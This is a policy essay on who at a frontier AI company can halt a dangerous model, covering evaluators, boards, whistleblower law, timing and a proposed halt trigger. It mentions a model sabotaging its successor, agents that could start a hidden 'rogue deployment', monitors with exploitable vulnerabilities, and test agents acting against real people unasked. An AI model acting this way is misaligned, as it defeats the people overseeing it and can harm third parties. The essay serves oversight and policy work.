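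Many people at an AI company could respond to a dangerous model. Suppose a model starts slipping flaws into its successor. An engineer notices odd results and assumes the safety team is investigating. The safety team has reported the model to the executives and is waiting for an answer, while the executives are waiting for the evaluators. The evaluators have put their concern in a report that the board will read next month. The training run continues in the meantime, even though everyone has done their job.

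The White House Accord on Super Intelligence sorts these hands into layers. President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, a company that trains frontier models should have:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use;
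2. an internal team that checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

This is a sensible way to organise checking, but the accord's four layers monitor, assess and report, and nobody has an explicit duty to halt. A company could comply by promptly reporting problems from layer to layer without halting its work. The accord also has no legal force, as Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei, who signed it, told reporters it was only "a start".

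The government sits outside the four layers. With it added, and with the engineers standing for the first layer, the chain looks like this:

| Link | What it sees | Can it stop the work? | What it risks by speaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | The newest models at work, every day | Only by disobeying, refusing or resigning | Jobs, shares, a lawsuit over confidentiality |
| Internal safety team | Test results and monitoring across the company | It can recommend a halt, and executives can refuse | Influence and budget |
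| Embedded evaluators | What the company agrees to show them | No | Access, at this company and others |
| Board committee | What the others report | Yes, if the full board backs it | Their seats, and a revolt by staff or shareholders |
| Government | What companies submit, and what it can find out | A release, yes. Internal research, doubtful | Officials' posts, if the president disagrees |

Knowledge shrinks from the top of the table to the bottom, while legal power mostly grows.

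### Engineers and the price of a warning

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic, specialised in the training stage where models learn from vast amounts of data, so he was close to the work he objected to. His post received more than 100 million views within a day, and dozens of politicians called for new rules. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment lead, wrote "Jacob is correct" and stayed in his job. Amodei's essay calling for a slower pace came out four days after Coxon resigned, though Amodei may well have been writing it already.

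Employees who resign can speak more freely, but they no longer see new developments inside the company. If they stay, they can keep watching and argue internally, but they also keep contributing to the work. Resignations might affect a lone racer more than a company with close competitors, because the engineers who leave have no equally advanced rival to join.

Employees who speak out have had reason to fear losing money. In 2024 departing OpenAI staff learned that the company could cancel shares they had already earned unless they signed a promise not to criticise it. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign. OpenAI dropped the condition after the news outlet Vox exposed it. A group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". It pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect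 people who report illegal conduct, but much of what worried the signers was legal.

California's SB 53 closes part of that gap. It bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for telling the authorities or a superior about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no other law. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and keep the people who use it informed. But the law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so a researcher like Coxon, who trained models, might not qualify. It also does not protect employees who only tell the public.

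### Are embedded evaluators independent?

Anthropic has promised outside evaluators employee-like access, but this is useful only if they are willing to embarrass the company, which Karpf doubts. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, who work inside banks because the government requires it and can fine a bank that obstructs them. Karpf expects evaluators without that government backing to act more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books until Enron collapsed.

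His argument is mostly about pay. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earn that much are probably paid by people with a stake in the company, while those who earn a fifth as much for similar work alongside Anthropic's staff will eventually apply for a job there. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

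METR appears to have some independence from the companies it evaluates. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from them, although they give it free use of their models. In May, METR (2026) publicly concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the staff survey on which the report relied. In November, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, METR said that the August report understated the acceleration. It probably would not have chosen that moment if it were trying to please the company.

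METR can also see things that no single company can. For the assessment summarised in its *Progress Report March - June 2026*, it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents working inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge.

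But Karpf's prediction about jobs came true almost immediately. During the Anthropic assessment, a member of METR's team discussed a job there and received an offer. That person declined, METR disclosed the conflict, and a colleague without one reviewed the work. Anthropic also ended a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR notes that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

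So Karpf seems to have been wrong so far about the evaluators' willingness to speak, but he and Gyges are right about the evaluators' power. A law could fix much of this by guaranteeing evaluators access, funding them through a levy on all large developers, and barring them from taking a job with a company for, say, two years after assessing it.

### The safety team, the board and the government

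The internal safety team depends on monitors that may not work. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that watches OpenAI's own agents and found vulnerabilities in it. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

Sam McCandlish, the responsible scaling officer, is the person at Anthropic most clearly in charge of this. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and he defended the redactions while admitting that they made the work harder to check. He is also a co-founder, which gives him more influence in the company than most safety staff have, and presumably a large stake in its success.

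On paper, the board is the strongest check because it can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023 for not being consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. The dispute was not about halting a dangerous model, and a board with a clear safety finding might fare better, but directors will remember how this attempt ended.

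The public can't tell how much the federal government sees, because its framework for reviewing frontier models is unpublished. Outsiders don't know whether officials ask about automated research, for example. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy organisations asked President Trump on 9 September to release the framework. Congress could find out a good deal without a new law. Mowshowitz backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and a committee could then read the evidence that the company redacted.

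### How long each link takes

Researchers often measure AI's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Suppose that this length doubles every 120 days. If work continues while people make up their minds, then after *t* days it has grown by

2^(*t*/120) − 1,

which is 8% after 14 days and 68% after 90.

| Decision | Time | Growth meanwhile |
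|---|---|---|
| An engineer ends a training run | Minutes | None |
| The Commerce Department orders Fable 5 withdrawn, counting from its release | 3 days | 2% |
| An auditor refers an imminent danger to Commerce, under the proposed FRONTIER Act | Up to 3 days | 2% |
| METR assesses Anthropic, from first day to publication | 85 days | 63% |
| A board committee that meets quarterly | Up to 90 days | 68% |
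| Countries agree a global framework, if they meet the UN's target | 1 year | About 720% |

Anthropic's own 14-day wait would give its safety team enough time to examine a new model closely. It is far too short for an assessment like METR's, which would barely fit within 90 days, the upper end of the range Amodei recommends for legislation.

The delays add up when each party waits for the one before it. If the safety team takes 14 days to write up its concern, the evaluators 85 to assess it, the committee 90 to meet and the auditor 3 to alert Commerce, the warning reaches Commerce after 192 days. By then AI can do tasks three times as long as it could at the start. If everyone hears on the first day and works in parallel, the slowest step takes 90 days.

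RSI would also shorten the doubling time while people deliberate. If it fell from 120 days to 60, growth would be 18% in two weeks and 183% in 90 days. People therefore need to make most of the decisions beforehand, so that they only have to take a measurement on the day.

### A worked allocation

Suppose Anthropic had no close rival and Congress wanted to settle these duties in advance. The numbers below are illustrative, but each addresses a weakness in the current arrangements.

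The trigger has two parts, and either is enough. The first is progress at twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, a baseline the law would fix to prevent later disputes. This part is met when the evaluators can't rule out a doubling, meaning that 2 lies within their margin of error. METR's range of 1.5 to 2.8 would have met it in October 2026, whatever Anthropic thought of the central estimate. Since the pace of progress is a late signal, the second part is based on who makes research decisions. Each month the evaluators draw 100 of these decisions at random and judge whether a person or an AI really made each one. The second part is met if they find that AI made at least 50.

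Such a trigger will sometimes go off too early, so the halt is narrow. The company stops using its newest models to develop their successors and stops any training run that depends on that work. Customers keep their access, and safety research continues.

The chief executive, Dario Amodei, must halt the system within 48 hours of the evaluators' notice. McCandlish would be the obvious alternative, but his superior could overrule him, and each could then blame the other. Amodei may not delegate the duty, but a named deputy takes it over when he can't be reached. On the assumptions above, the length of tasks AI can complete grows by about 1% in those 48 hours.

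The evaluators notify Amodei, the board committee and the Commerce Department simultaneously. If Amodei hasn't stopped after 48 hours, Commerce must order him to, and a federal judge must confirm or cancel the order within a week. Commerce can impose or prolong a halt but can't order the company to resume, which matters when the president wants to win a race. Until Congress passes such a law, Anthropic could write the same power into its own rules and give it to the board committee. That would be weaker, since the board could later revoke that power.

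AISI has shown on a small scale how a rule for restarting might work. During one of its cyber tests, agents took sustained action against real people without being asked to. The institute paused its riskiest tests and committed to tightening control of internet access, monitoring the tests live, and reviewing their design before resuming them. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute had made these changes by the start of October and resumed most of the work.

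A company with billions at stake should not judge its own compliance, as AISI did. Instead, the evaluators would plant acts of sabotage in the halted models' work, and the company's monitors would have to catch an agreed share of them, including when the monitors can't read the model's reasoning. The evaluators would see all the evidence unredacted, and both they and Commerce would have to sign off before the halt could end. The halt would have no automatic end date. If the monitors passed only for some kinds of research, the company could restart those first, beginning with experiments in which people still choose what to try next.
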